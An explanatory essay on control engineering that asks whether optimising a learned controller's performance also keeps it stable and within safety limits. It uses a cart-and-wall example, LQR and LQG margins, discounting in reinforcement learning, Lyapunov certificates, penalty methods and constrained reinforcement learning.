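# Does optimising a learned controller's performance also keep it safe?

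## What a learned controller is asked to do

Feedback control steers a machine by measuring what it does and correcting it. A cruise control measures a car's speed and moves the throttle, and an autopilot measures an aircraft's attitude and moves its control surfaces. Engineers call the machine the plant, and the device or program that computes the correction the controller. The two form a closed loop, because each acts on the other. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) gives the steam engine's governor as an early example. As the engine speeds up, the governor's spinning balls swing outward, and a linkage then closes the throttle. Åström and Murray also warn that feedback can itself make a machine oscillate or go out of control.

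Most controllers contain a few numbers that someone has to choose. A neural network can choose them or replace the controller altogether. The network is a function with adjustable weights, and training adjusts them to lower a cost, a single number that measures how badly the machine performed. Machines also have limits they must not cross, however well they perform on average. Whether lowering the cost also keeps a machine within its limits depends on details that are easier to see in a very small machine than in an aircraft.

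### A cart and a wall

A 1 kg cart stands at rest on a straight track. Its position is x and its velocity is v. It starts at x = −0.2 m, its target is at x = 0, and there is a wall just past the target at x = +0.05 m. A motor applies a force u of at most 2 N in either direction. Something unknown, perhaps a slope in the track, adds a push d of at most 0.5 N in either direction. Because the mass is 1 kg, the acceleration is u + d.

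A simple control law for the cart is

u = −kx − cv.

The first term pulls the cart towards the target like a spring, and the second resists motion like a damper. The numbers k and c, called gains, set how strongly the controller reacts to an error and to its rate of change. Adding a third term, proportional to the accumulated error, gives the proportional–integral–derivative controller, or PID. According to Åström and Murray, PID solves more than 95% of industrial control problems, though many of these controllers leave out the derivative term.

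The accumulated-error term, or integral term, corrects the offset caused by a steady push. Suppose the push is 0.5 N towards the wall. Without the integral term, the cart can only come to rest where the spring force balances the push, at x = 0.5/k. With k = 4 N/m, that is 0.125 m, well past the wall. Stopping short of the wall requires k above 10 N/m, but then the formula gives a starting force of more than 2 N, which the motor cannot deliver (engineers call this actuator saturation). The integral term removes the offset once the loop has settled, but the cart may have hit the wall by then.

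### Where the neural network sits

The most direct use of a network is to command the force itself. The network takes in position and velocity and outputs the force u, with no spring or damper left. Drone racing has moved to this approach. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose network, with three layers of 64 neurons, sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The drone won an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and beat three human champion pilots in a knockout tournament.

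A network can instead estimate what the designer does not know. On the cart, it would output a guess d̂ of the push, and the control law would subtract it: u = −kx − cv − d̂. If the guess is wrong by 0.1 N, the cart rests 0.1/k from the target. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, call this indirect control and use "direct control" for cases where the network shapes the command.

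The arrangement that matters most here is a learned tuner, a network that outputs the gains k and c rather than a force or an estimate. The ordinary law then computes the force from these gains. Whatever the network's weights, the force at any moment is still that of some spring and some damper, so an engineer can examine what happens for every pair of gains the tuner can produce. If the network commanded the force directly, the engineer would have to consider a far larger family of laws.

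It also matters when the tuning happens. Tuning before deployment produces fixed numbers, so the machine goes into service with a conventional controller. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc, 2026) writes PID as a small recurrent network whose three trainable weights correspond one-to-one to the three gains. It trains the network over a single time step to minimise a weighted square of the next state plus a weighted square of the action, averaged over a fixed distribution of starting states. If the action enters the plant's equation linearly and the three error signals vary independently enough, this average is a bowl-shaped quadratic in the gains, so gradient descent reaches its single lowest point from any start. The paper explicitly makes no claim that this one-step optimum stabilises the plant over an infinite horizon.

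A controller that tunes its own parameters as it runs is called adaptive. *Design of Adaptive PID Controller Based On Asynchronous Advantage Actor Critic Learning* (2026) describes such a controller for a quadcopter, in which a network reads the two most recent control inputs and states, together with the latest PID errors, and outputs new gains. The gains and the flight affect each other, so an engineer can no longer read the gains off as constants before take-off.

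Emami and colleagues describe how NASA and Boeing tested both pre-trained and online learning on a modified F-15B fighter between 1999 and 2009. The early flights used pre-trained networks to estimate how the aircraft responds to its controls. From 2003 the estimates could change in the air, though the flight controls never made full use of them. In flights from 2006 to 2008, an online network contributed to the control command and improved pitch performance under simulated structural damage. The results with control-surface faults were mixed, ranging from a slight gain in pitch response to occasional roll oscillations that the pilot's own corrections helped sustain. Emami and colleagues also warn that, in direct schemes generally, fast learning comes with high gains that can saturate actuators and excite dynamics the design model leaves out, such as actuator lag or flexing.

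### A total and a limit

The performance objective for the cart can be the standard one from optimal control, squared error plus squared effort, summed over the whole run:

J = ∫ (x² + 0.01u²) dt.

The factor 0.01 sets the weight of effort relative to error. The safety constraint is that x never exceeds 0.05 m. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sets up the general problem in the same two parts. The cost is the sum of the stage costs over the time steps, plus a terminal cost. The hard constraint is an inequality that must hold at each step, which in this example is x − 0.05 ≤ 0.

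Performance is measured as a sum over time, so a controller can make up for a bad half-second by doing well in the next three, and the total does not show which half-second was bad. Safety is an inequality that must hold at every instant, so doing well later cannot make up for a violation. Four settings of the two gains show how much the two criteria can differ. The costs below are for a run without the push, and all the positions are those the cart would reach if the wall were not there.

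| k (N/m) | c (N·s/m) | Cost J | Furthest x, no push | Furthest x, steady 0.5 N push towards the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.47 | 0.0179 | 0.009 m | 0.061 m |
| 20 | 10 | 0.0189 | does not pass 0 | 0.025 m |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.0230 | 0.056 m | 0.216 m |
| 4 | 4 | 0.0258 | does not pass 0 | 0.125 m |

The setting with the lowest J stops short of the wall without the push but hits it with the push. The setting with the second-lowest J stays within the limit for any push up to 0.5 N, steady or varying. The third hits the wall even without a push, yet its J is lower than that of the fourth, which without the push approaches the target slowly and never passes it. If the wall did not stop the cart in the third run, the cart would spend about half a second beyond the wall's position, and that time contributes well under a tenth of J.

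An obvious way to make a controller respect a safety limit is to add a large penalty to its cost function for crossing the limit. Brunke and colleagues class this as the weakest of three levels of safety. At the strongest level, the constraint holds at every step. At the middle level, it holds with at least a stated probability. At the weakest, training only encourages the controller to satisfy it, through a penalty or a cap on the expected total violation. Because a penalty is just one term in a sum, gains in the other terms can outweigh it.

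Bahnam and colleagues trained six networks for the drone racing competition, all with the same penalty weight for a crash but with other settings that differed. The fastest completed one of its four real flights, in 16.56 seconds. The slowest completed 38 of 43, in 23.69 seconds on average, and the four in between completed from 67% to 78% of theirs. Bahnam and colleagues see a clear trade-off between speed and robustness, but four flights are very few, and speed was not the only thing that varied. In simulation, the fastest network was also the most reliable, finishing 94 runs in 100, ahead of the next two at 86. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in the drone's vision-based estimate of its position, which the simulator did not model accurately. The fastest network was a reasonable choice for the race, since only the best time counted in the main event, but it would be a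 poor choice for a machine that works next to people.

### Stability is a different property again

Control engineers have long offered a guarantee, usually of stability. A stable closed loop that starts near its target stays near it and returns to it. *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning* (Quan, 2026) illustrates this with the usual picture of a ball, which rolls back when nudged at the bottom of a bowl but rolls away when nudged on top of a hill. In Åström and Murray's formal definition, a target is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every motion starting within δ of the target stays within ε of it for all time. If nearby motions also converge to the target, it is asymptotically stable, which is the sense that matters for the cart.

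The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. In the picture, it is the energy of the ball, which friction drains until the ball lies at the bottom. For the cart without a push, and while the motor is not saturated, a suitable function is

V = ½v² + ½kx²,

the kinetic energy plus the energy stored in the imaginary spring. Its rate of change works out as −cv², which is never positive when c is. The rate is zero whenever the cart is momentarily at rest, even away from the target. But the spring force then sets the cart moving again, and a theorem that Åström and Murray give under the names of Krasovski and Lasalle closes the gap: the cart converges to x = 0.

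An invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. The ball in the bowl, for example, never climbs above the height from which it was let go. For the cart, the states with V no larger than its starting value form an invariant set, which is an ellipse in the plane of position and velocity. The cart starts at rest 0.2 m to one side of the target, so the ellipse reaches 0.2 m to the other side, whatever the value of k. The wall is only a quarter of that distance from the target, so the ellipse extends past it.

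The stability proof holds, but it does not rule out a collision. This proof shows that the loop in the third row of the table is stable, yet the cart hits the wall on its first swing. Under the definition of stability, the analyst can choose a starting point as close to the target as necessary, but the cart's actual starting point and the wall's position are fixed.

Staying safe doesn't guarantee good performance either. Suppose the force is u = −4(x + 0.1), which acts like a spring centred 10 cm short of the target, with no damper. With no outside push, the cart swings between −0.2 m and 0 forever, about once every three seconds. It never comes within 5 cm of the wall, but it doesn't settle at the target.

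Papers use the word "safety" in different ways, which can mislead. Brunke and colleagues count stability among the safety constraints. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) equates safety with the invariance of a chosen set, and notes that an asymptotically stable set is always invariant. That is correct, but the set that a stability proof shows to be invariant may differ from the set the cart must stay in to remain on the right side of the wall. To prove that the cart stays on that side, one looks instead for a barrier function, which is positive in the safe region and zero on its edge.

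A designer cannot always get both stability and safety by combining a proof of each. *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation* (2026) needs an explicit assumption to exclude plants for which one control achieves stability and another achieves safety, but no single control achieves both. Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025) show in *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* that a strictly compatible pair of Lyapunov and barrier functions exists exactly when a single smooth Lyapunov function certifies both properties, so without such a function any pair must conflict somewhere.

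### The question in exact form

Let θ be the numbers that training sets, such as the pair (k, c), and let Θ be the set of values training may choose. θ is safe if the cart stays at or below x = 0.05 m at every instant, for every push of at most 0.5 N. A designer would like a threshold J* such that every θ in Θ with a cost below J* is safe. J* must also be above the lowest cost that training can reach, because otherwise training could never find a θ with a cost below J*.

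For the cart, no such threshold exists if Θ contains all four rows of the table, because the row with the lowest J is unsafe. The answer changes if Θ is narrower. If k is fixed at 20 and c is at least 9, every setting keeps the idealised cart off the wall, whatever its J, so training can lower J as far as that range allows without breaking the limit. Some design methods aim to guarantee this kind of safety for a whole range of settings. One is sliding-mode control, which forces a chosen combination of error and error rate to zero. The general question is for which plants, performance objectives and parameter ranges a lower J implies that the plant keeps its limit.

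## When the best-performing controller is also stable

A fairly general result in optimal control is that, under explicit conditions, a controller that minimises the total cost is stable. The proof uses the cost itself. In some cases the same proof also shows that the controller keeps the system within a safety limit, but it does not show this for the cart and its wall.

### The cost still to come

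Let z be the state of the plant (for the cart, its position and velocity) and ℓ(z, u) be the stage cost, the amount one step adds to the total cost. The cost-to-go V(z) is the total cost from z onwards under the best controller. In reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, researchers call V the value function and the controller a policy.

Suppose the sum runs over all future steps and counts each of them in full. Then the total from z is the cost of the next step plus the total from the state that follows:

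V(z) = ℓ(z, u) + V(next z).

This is the Bellman equation. Moving one term across gives

V(next z) − V(z) = −ℓ(z, u).

So V falls at every step by the cost of that step. In continuous time the same argument gives dV/dt = −ℓ. If the stage cost is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, then so is V, and V keeps falling until the plant reaches the target. V is therefore a Lyapunov function, which means the closed loop is stable.

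The argument needs V to be finite, so some controller must be able to bring the plant to the target at a finite total cost. It also needs a stage cost that is positive away from the target. The cost x² + 0.01u² from the table of gains is a borderline case because it ignores speed, so it is zero when the cart rolls through the target position with the motor off. Costs like this still work if no motion can continue for long without adding to the total, a condition control engineers call detectability.

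The argument also applies to controllers that are not optimal. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) points out that the remaining cost of any fixed controller obeys the same equation. With some extra assumptions on the stage cost, that remaining cost is also a Lyapunov function, although the region where it proves stability may be small or even empty. Minimising the undiscounted sum makes this region as large as possible, and under mild assumptions the resulting controller is stable from every start. The threshold J* for stability is therefore about as loose as a designer could hope for, since, roughly speaking, any controller with a finite undiscounted cost from every start meets it.

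The safety result follows from the same equation. Because V never rises, the states with V no larger than its starting value form an invariant set. If that whole set lies inside the safe region, the plant stays within its limit. If part of it lies outside, the argument doesn't settle whether it does. So and Fan state that minimising the cost alone does not guarantee the limit is met, so they add it to the optimisation as a hard constraint. The stability proof they rely on then no longer applies directly, and they leave extending it to future work.

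### The cart again

Take the cart with no push, and give equal weight to position, speed and effort:

J = ∫ (x² + v² + u²) dt.

The optimal controller and its cost-to-go are

u = −x − √3v, V = √3x² + 2xv + √3v².

Differentiating V along the motion gives dV/dt = −(x² + v² + u²), as expected from the general argument. The controller acts like a spring of 1 N/m and a damper of √3 N·s/m. Starting from rest at x = −0.2 m, the cart overshoots the target by about 0.9 mm, far short of the wall at 50 mm.

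V does not prove this. At the start V is √3 × 0.04, or about 0.069, and the states with V no larger than that form a tilted ellipse that extends to x = ±0.245 m. V therefore guarantees only that the cart stays within 0.245 m of the target, which is nearly five times the distance from the target to the wall. For the ellipse to fit on the safe side of the wall, the cart would have to start at rest within 0.041 m of the target.

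With more work, the cost can yield a better answer. For a force u other than the optimal force u*, the derivative of V becomes

dV/dt = −(x² + v² + u²) + (u − u*)².

Adding this up over a run that ends at the target shows that a controller's cost exceeds the optimum by the integral of (u − u*)². To reach the wall, the force must depart from u* enough to add at least about 0.0084 to the cost. Any controller with a cost less than 12% above the optimum therefore keeps this cart off the wall. This gives a threshold J* above the lowest cost that training can reach, but it holds only for a single starting point and only if the cart isn't pushed.

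A steady push of 0.5 N towards the wall would make the cart hit it, because the spring only balances the push at x = 0.5 m, ten times as far from the target as the wall. The Lyapunov argument also fails, because when the cart is at rest at position x, the rate of change of V is now 2x(0.5 − x), which is positive everywhere between the target and x = 0.5 m. The controller is still optimal for the problem the designer wrote down, which did not include the push.

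More weight on position makes the spring stiffer, since the optimal k is the square root of the weight on x² divided by the weight on u². The system rests short of the wall only if this ratio is above 100. The cost used in the table of gains, x² + 0.01u², has a ratio of exactly 100, which puts its optimal gains, k = 10 and c = 4.47, on the boundary. These are the gains in the first row, so no other row has a lower J.

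Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026) treat this kind of error in general in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*. They compute the optimal controller on a model, apply it to a different plant, and measure the mismatch relative to the size of the state and the control. If this relative mismatch is small enough and the discounting discussed below is mild enough, the real loop is exponentially stable, meaning that the distance to the target shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential. Their bounds on the tolerable mismatch hold for every horizon, whereas earlier bounds got worse as the controller looked further ahead and failed for an infinite horizon.

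The measure requires the model to be exact at the target. A model with a slightly wrong mass for the cart meets this requirement, because its error vanishes when the cart is at rest with no force on it. A constant push on the cart violates the requirement, because the mismatch it causes remains at the target. For such mismatch, Moldenhauer and colleagues expect only practical stability, in which the plant settles into some neighbourhood of the target. The pushed cart does settle, but the wall lies inside that neighbourhood.

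### How much error an optimal controller tolerates

For linear plants with quadratic costs, engineers have had firmer guarantees for decades. The optimal controller for such a problem is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, and the cart's controller is one. Moldenhauer and colleagues trace the first guarantee to Kalman in 1964, and Safonov and Athans extended it in 1977 to plants with several control inputs. In continuous time, according to Postlethwaite's *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers* (2000), the loop stays stable if the control acts at half its nominal strength or any greater strength. It also tolerates at least 60 degrees of extra phase lag, which is a delay of a sixth of a cycle at the frequency where the loop is most easily upset. A controller that samples its measurements approaches these margins only as its sampling rate rises. The cost must also contain no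 products of state and control, according to Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design*.

The cart's stability margins exceed the guaranteed ones. Its phase margin is about 72 degrees, so the motor could respond 0.7 s late before the loop became unstable, and the loop stays stable at any positive motor strength. But stability margins don't limit overshoot, so the cart can still hit the wall if the motor is weak. At half strength the overshoot grows from 0.9 mm to 17 mm, and at a fifth of nominal strength the cart would reach 53 mm, past the wall.

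All these figures assume that the controller knows the full state. Usually it has to estimate part of the state from noisy measurements, and the standard optimal estimator for a linear plant is the Kalman filter. An LQR fed by a Kalman filter is a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. It is also optimal, for a cost averaged over the noise. But in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978), John Doyle showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins.

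The proof is a counterexample with two states, one control and one measurement. Let m be the actuator's true strength relative to the strength the filter assumes, so that m = 1 when the model is right. Doyle shows that the loop is unstable if m exceeds

1 + 1/(df), with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ),

where q is the weight on the state in the cost and σ is the intensity of the noise that disturbs the plant. With q = σ = 1, an actuator 6% stronger than the model is enough to destabilise the loop. As q and σ grow, the tolerance shrinks towards zero, and a similar condition limits errors in the other direction. Doyle adds that the plant need not be unstable to begin with for the margins to vanish.

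A later set of notes, *doyle counterexample*, computes the margins on the same plant. With the full state, the LQR tolerates any strength from 0.47 upwards and 62 degrees of lag. The LQG controller tolerates only strengths from 0.92 to 1.06 and 9 degrees of lag. A PID controller tuned by a standard rule tolerates any strength from 0.33 upwards and 46 degrees of lag, which is much closer to the LQR than to the LQG controller. The notes also show that, under a different noise model, designing the filter for very strong process noise restores the LQG controller's margins almost to those of the LQR. Doyle had proposed something similar, giving up some of the filter's optimality to gain robustness.

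Many learned controllers, including the drone-racing networks of Bahnam and colleagues, act on state estimates, as LQG controllers do. Doyle's theorem does not cover nonlinear networks, but it shows that optimality alone does not guarantee robustness once an estimator is in the loop.

### What discounting does

Reinforcement learning rarely minimises a plain sum. It usually multiplies the cost of the kth future step by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later steps count for less. There are good reasons to do this. Discounting helps the standard algorithms converge, and a smaller γ generally lets a program learn from less data. But the Bellman equation becomes V(z) = ℓ(z, u) + γV(next z), and the change in V is now

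V(next z) − V(z) = [(1 − γ)V(z) − ℓ(z, u)] / γ.

V falls only where the stage cost exceeds (1 − γ)V. The closer γ is to 1, the easier this is to satisfy.

An optimal policy can be unstable when future costs are discounted. Consider a plant whose state is a single number x. At each step the next state is 2x + u, so without control the state doubles. The stage cost is x² + 10u², which penalises control effort heavily. Without discounting, the optimal policy is u = −1.52x, and the closed loop multiplies the state by about 0.48 per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.2, the optimal policy is u = −0.14x and the multiplier is about 1.86, so the state diverges. The table compares these two policies with a third that holds the state constant. All three start at x = 1.

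| Policy | Multiplier per step | State after ten steps | Total cost with γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for γ = 0.2 | 1.86 | 485 | 3.9 |
| Hold the state, u = −x | 1 | 1 | 13.75 |
| Optimal without discounting | 0.48 | 0.0007 | 25.2 |

The diverging policy has a finite cost because the square of the state grows by a factor of 3.4 per step while the weight shrinks by a factor of 5. Every stable policy proportional to x has a cost above 13.75, at least three and a half times the optimum. Better training would not help here, since a perfect optimiser would return the unstable policy.

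de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, explain exactly what the discounted V does certify. For a linear plant, it is a Lyapunov function for an imaginary loop in which the state shrinks by an extra factor of √γ at every step. In the example that loop multiplies the state by 0.83 and is stable, but it is not the real loop. Nor does lowering γ always make matters steadily worse. De Brusse and colleagues give a two-state plant whose optimal loop is unstable for γ between 0.02 and 0.12 and stable both above and below that range.

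A designer who knows the plant can compute the multiplier. In the example, the optimal policy is stable when γ is above 10/21 (about 0.48). If the effort term is u² instead of 10u², the threshold drops to 1/3. Without a model, the designer has to rely on V, and tests based on V tend to fail to certify some stable policies. On the two-state plant, an older test certifies stability only for γ of at least 0.97. A new test from de Brusse and colleagues certifies it from 0.30, and they obtain an exact test by adding a suitable quadratic term to V.

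They also offer methods for cases where the optimal gain is unstable. One searches for the stabilising gain closest to the optimal one, and on the two-state plant it raises the discounted cost by less than 0.1%. Another starts from a gain known to be stable and repeatedly mixes in some of the improved gain that a standard algorithm proposes, keeping the share small enough that every intermediate gain is stable and the cost never rises. Requiring stability evidently worsens performance by an amount that depends on the plant: almost nothing in their example, and a factor of more than three in the one above.

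Cutting the sum short has much the same effect as discounting. Suppose a designer minimises only the square of the next state plus ten times the square of the action, a one-step objective like the one Félix-Arredondo and colleagues use to train their PID network. For the doubling plant, this gives u = −(2/11)x, which multiplies the state by 1.82 at each step, so the state diverges again.

However, discounting can also help. Moldenhauer and colleagues show an example where it increases the model error that their stability bound allows, because errors far in the future count for less too.

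### What holds for learned policies

Training almost never finds the exact optimum, so a useful theorem has to say how far from optimal a policy may be. Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022) state one in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. Let Q(z) be the part of the stage cost that depends on the state. Suppose the optimal cost-to-go is at most C times Q(z), and the policy's cost-to-go exceeds the optimal one by at most δ times Q(z), in every state. The policy is then stable if

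C + δ < 1/(1 − γ).

For the doubling plant with γ = 0.99, C is about 31 and the right-hand side is 100. A policy whose cost is three times the optimum from every state therefore still passes the test. For γ below about 0.97, even the optimal policy fails, although the true threshold is 0.48. Without discounting, the right-hand side is infinite and any finite δ satisfies the test, which agrees with So and Fan's observation.

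The theorem's condition is hard to meet because it must hold in every state. Q(z) goes to zero at the target, so the policy's excess cost has to vanish there too. Training usually lowers an average over many starting states, and a small error near the target hardly affects that average. In *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024), Quartz, Zhou and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning typically guarantees only practical stability, and they describe policies that keep oscillating around the target. To fix this, they estimate a linear model from data collected near the target, compute the LQR gain for it, and train the network so that its slope at the target matches that gain. After training, they subtract whatever output the network still gives at the target. They then use a solver to check formally that the resulting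 policies meet the Lyapunov conditions.

Other researchers keep the trained policy as it is and look for a better certificate. In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) start from the policy's value function and add a correction, which for nonlinear plants is a second neural network. They require a weighted average of the resulting function's values over the next M steps to be lower than its present value, so the function need not fall at every step. For the doubling plant with cost x² + u², the optimal policy is stable when γ is above 1/3. The one-step test works only when γ is above 0.81. Looking two steps ahead lowers that threshold to 0.62, and larger M brings it close to 1/3. They also use the method to certify policies trained on two standard collections of simulated control tasks.

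The relaxation matters for safety because a function that may rise for a few steps no longer has invariant level sets. The cart could leave the set it started in and hit the wall before coming back. Long and colleagues describe how to construct an ordinary Lyapunov function from a generalised one. A designer who must enforce a limit would need to construct that function and check its level sets against the limit.

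Another approach changes the cost so that stability no longer requires γ to be close to 1. Westenbroek and colleagues add to the stage cost the change at each step in a control Lyapunov function W, an energy-like function that some available control can always decrease. For the doubling plant with cost x² + 10u² and γ = 0.2, even the rough guess W = 20x² lowers the optimal multiplier from 1.86 to 0.63. If W is the undiscounted cost-to-go, the optimal policy is the undiscounted one for every γ, including zero. On hardware, the method fine-tuned a four-legged robot's walking controller with about five minutes of data and learned to swing up a pole on a cart from a single ten-second run.

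Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) go further in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, and prove exponential stability near the target at any discount rate. In continuous time, let later costs carry the weight e^(−rt). Their stage cost is βW plus a penalty whenever W falls more slowly than at a chosen rate λ. Some controller makes W fall at least that fast and so never incurs the penalty, and its total cost is at most βW/(r + λ). The optimal V can be no larger. The stage cost is always at least βW, hence at least (r + λ)V. With discounting, dV/dt = rV − ℓ, so

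dV/dt ≤ rV − (r + λ)V = −λV.

The discount rate cancels out. Olkin and colleagues check the bounds numerically on the cart (without a wall) and on a cart with a pole, then use the reward to train a humanoid robot to walk. The theorem assumes that W is a true control Lyapunov function for the plant. It also assumes that training finds the optimal policy, which nobody can confirm for a humanoid.

Without a model, the guarantees become statistical. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) derives a stability guarantee from a finite number of samples, so the guarantee holds only with some probability. It also shows that REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-training algorithms, is a special case of its method in which the stage cost serves as the Lyapunov function. This may help explain why ordinary training so often produces stable controllers, but running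 REINFORCE does not show whether the resulting controller is stable. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, train a Lyapunov function alongside the policy and reuse data from earlier policies, which makes better use of each trial. Their evidence comes from simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor. A learned Lyapunov function is an approximation, and it proves stability only after someone has checked that it falls throughout the region of interest.

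Persistent random noise keeps the state from ever coming to rest, which changes what can be proved. *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) shows that the discounted value function still serves as a certificate in this case if the running cost outweighs the discounted value far from the target. The function then falls on average when the state is far from the target but may rise when it is near.

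Learning V by solving the Bellman equation can also go wrong, because the equation can have more than one solution. For the undiscounted doubling plant with cost x² + 10u², both V = 31.3x² and V = −0.32x² solve it. The second solution gives a policy that multiplies the state by 2.07 per step. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) proves for linear plants in continuous time that at most one solution gives a stable loop, and that none does under fast discounting. In this example, the second solution can be ruled out because it is negative, and a sum of squares cannot be. Training a network only to satisfy the equation does not include such a check unless the designer adds one.

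### The conditions together

Good performance implies stability when all of the following hold:

- The stage cost is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, or at least no motion away from the target can go on without adding to it.
- Some controller can reach the target at a finite total cost.
- The sum covers the whole future. If it is discounted, the stage cost exceeds (1 − γ)V in every state other than the target, or a separate test shows that the loop is stable.
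- The policy's excess cost is finite and, with discounting, small relative to the stage cost in every state, including states close to the target.
- The model's error is small and vanishes at the target.
- The controller measures the full state, or someone has checked the margins with the estimator in the loop.

For the same proof to show that the cart stays off the wall, the cart's starting level set would also have to lie on the safe side. The optimal controller above meets every condition on the list when there is no push, but it fails this additional one.

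## Where better performance works against a limit

Better performance can bring a machine closer to its limit, even when the model is exact and training finds the true optimum. This happens in several ways, which need different remedies.

### Averages hide rare peaks

Suppose the steady 0.5 N push towards the wall acts in one run in a hundred, and the designer knows this. Training minimises the cost J from the table of gains, averaged over runs of three seconds. The gains k = 10, c = 4.47 have an average cost of 0.0180 and the gains k = 20, c = 10 have one of 0.0190, so training picks the first pair. As the table showed, only the second pair keeps a pushed cart off the wall. (The costs again assume that the wall is not there.)

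A pushed run has a higher cost with the first pair, 0.032 against 0.028, but pushed runs are too rare for this to affect the average much. The second pair has the lower average only if the push acts in more than about one run in five. The average weights each run by how often it occurs, and J includes no extra penalty for a collision.

### The optimum often lies on the limit

A chemical reactor may yield more when it runs hotter, and a vehicle arrives sooner when it brakes later. In such cases, performance improves as the safety margin shrinks, so the setting that performs best leaves no margin.

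The cart behaves this way if the designer wants it to reach the target as early as possible. With k = 10 and no push, less damping (a lower c) gets the cart to the target sooner but makes it overshoot further. With c = 4.47, it first reaches the target after 1.05 s and overshoots by 9 mm. The fastest setting that keeps the cart from going past the wall is c = 2.55, which gets it to the target in 0.69 s and overshoots by exactly 50 mm, so the slightest push towards the wall would cause a collision.

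Optimisation theory handles such a limit by putting a price on it. Let T be the arrival time, M the furthest position the cart reaches and L the position of the wall. Instead of minimising T subject to M ≤ L, one minimises

T + λ(M − L)

and chooses λ, the Lagrange multiplier, so that the minimum falls at M = L. The multiplier is the rate at which T would improve if the wall moved back. Here it is about 3.5 s per metre, so an extra centimetre of room would save about 0.03 s. If the fastest setting stopped well short of the wall anyway, λ would be zero. A constraint with a positive multiplier is called binding, and when a constraint is binding, whoever tunes for performance gains by using up whatever margin is left.

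### A finite penalty puts a price on violations

Designers often replace the limit with a penalty. Consider a process that runs at a set point r, which the operator may place anywhere up to the limit L. Each step earns a reward of r. The actual value scatters around r with a Gaussian spread of 1, and each step on which it exceeds L costs a penalty c (in this example c is the penalty, not the cart's damping). If the operator keeps a margin z = L − r, the average reward per step is

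L − z − c·Q(z),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Setting the derivative to zero gives

c·φ(z) = 1,

where φ is the normal density. The left side is the penalty that a little more margin would save, and the right side is the reward it would cost.

| Penalty c | Best margin z | Steps that violate | Expected violations in 36,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.33% | about 120 |
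| 10,000 | 4.1 | 0.0023% | 0.8 |
| 700,000 | 5.0 | 0.00003% | 0.01 |

With a penalty ten thousand times the value of one unit of set point, the optimal operator still has a 57% chance of at least one violation in an hour (36,000 steps at ten steps a second), if the steps are independent. Its violation rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the penalty but never reaches zero.

The example also depends on the rule that r may not exceed L. Without that rule and with c = 100, any set point more than 97 above the limit would beat the careful optimum. Every step would violate the limit, but the penalty would stay at 100 while the reward kept growing with the set point. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that command robots from images and instructions, avoids fixed penalties partly because they can still favour high-reward trajectories that exceed the allowed cost.

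The right weight is also hard to guess. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), controllers trained with small fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2 accumulated high constraint costs. A version that adjusted the weight during training had the lowest violation rate.

### The objective may leave the hazard out

A penalty can only discourage violations that someone has thought to measure. Suppose a robot arm holds its position like a spring of stiffness k, in N/m. A load of 10 N displaces it by 10/k metres, and if it meets a hard surface 1 mm before its target, it presses on the surface with a force of 0.001k newtons. Raising k from 10,000 to 100,000 N/m reduces the tracking error under load from 1 mm to 0.1 mm but increases the contact force from 10 N to 100 N. If the objective contains only the tracking error, optimising it makes the arm stiffer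 and so increases the force on whatever the arm touches.

Wear is easy to miss for a similar reason. Adding a ripple of 0.1 N at 50 cycles a second to the cart's motor force raises J by less than 1% over a three-second run, but it makes the motor reverse a hundred times a second while the cart rests at the target.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a set of simulated robot tasks. In one, a small robot collects goals in an arena with hazards. The researchers trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a reward that ignores the hazards. In the episode they show, the robot drives straight through the hazards and reaches 33 goals. A policy trained to limit contact with the hazards goes around most of them and still reaches 31. In another task, which rewards circling a point at a set distance, the PPO robot spends the whole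 episode outside the permitted boundary.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the hazard in a separate signal, called the cost, and sets a budget d for it. The problem is then to

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d,

where E denotes the average over runs. In this setting "cost" measures only violations, unlike J, which measures performance. Researchers often discount both totals.

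Most methods adjust a multiplier, λ, during training. After each batch of runs, they add to λ an amount proportional to the measured average cost minus the limit d, and they keep λ from going below zero. Meanwhile, they train the policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost. The designer therefore chooses d and the algorithm sets λ, so the designer doesn't have to guess a fixed penalty.

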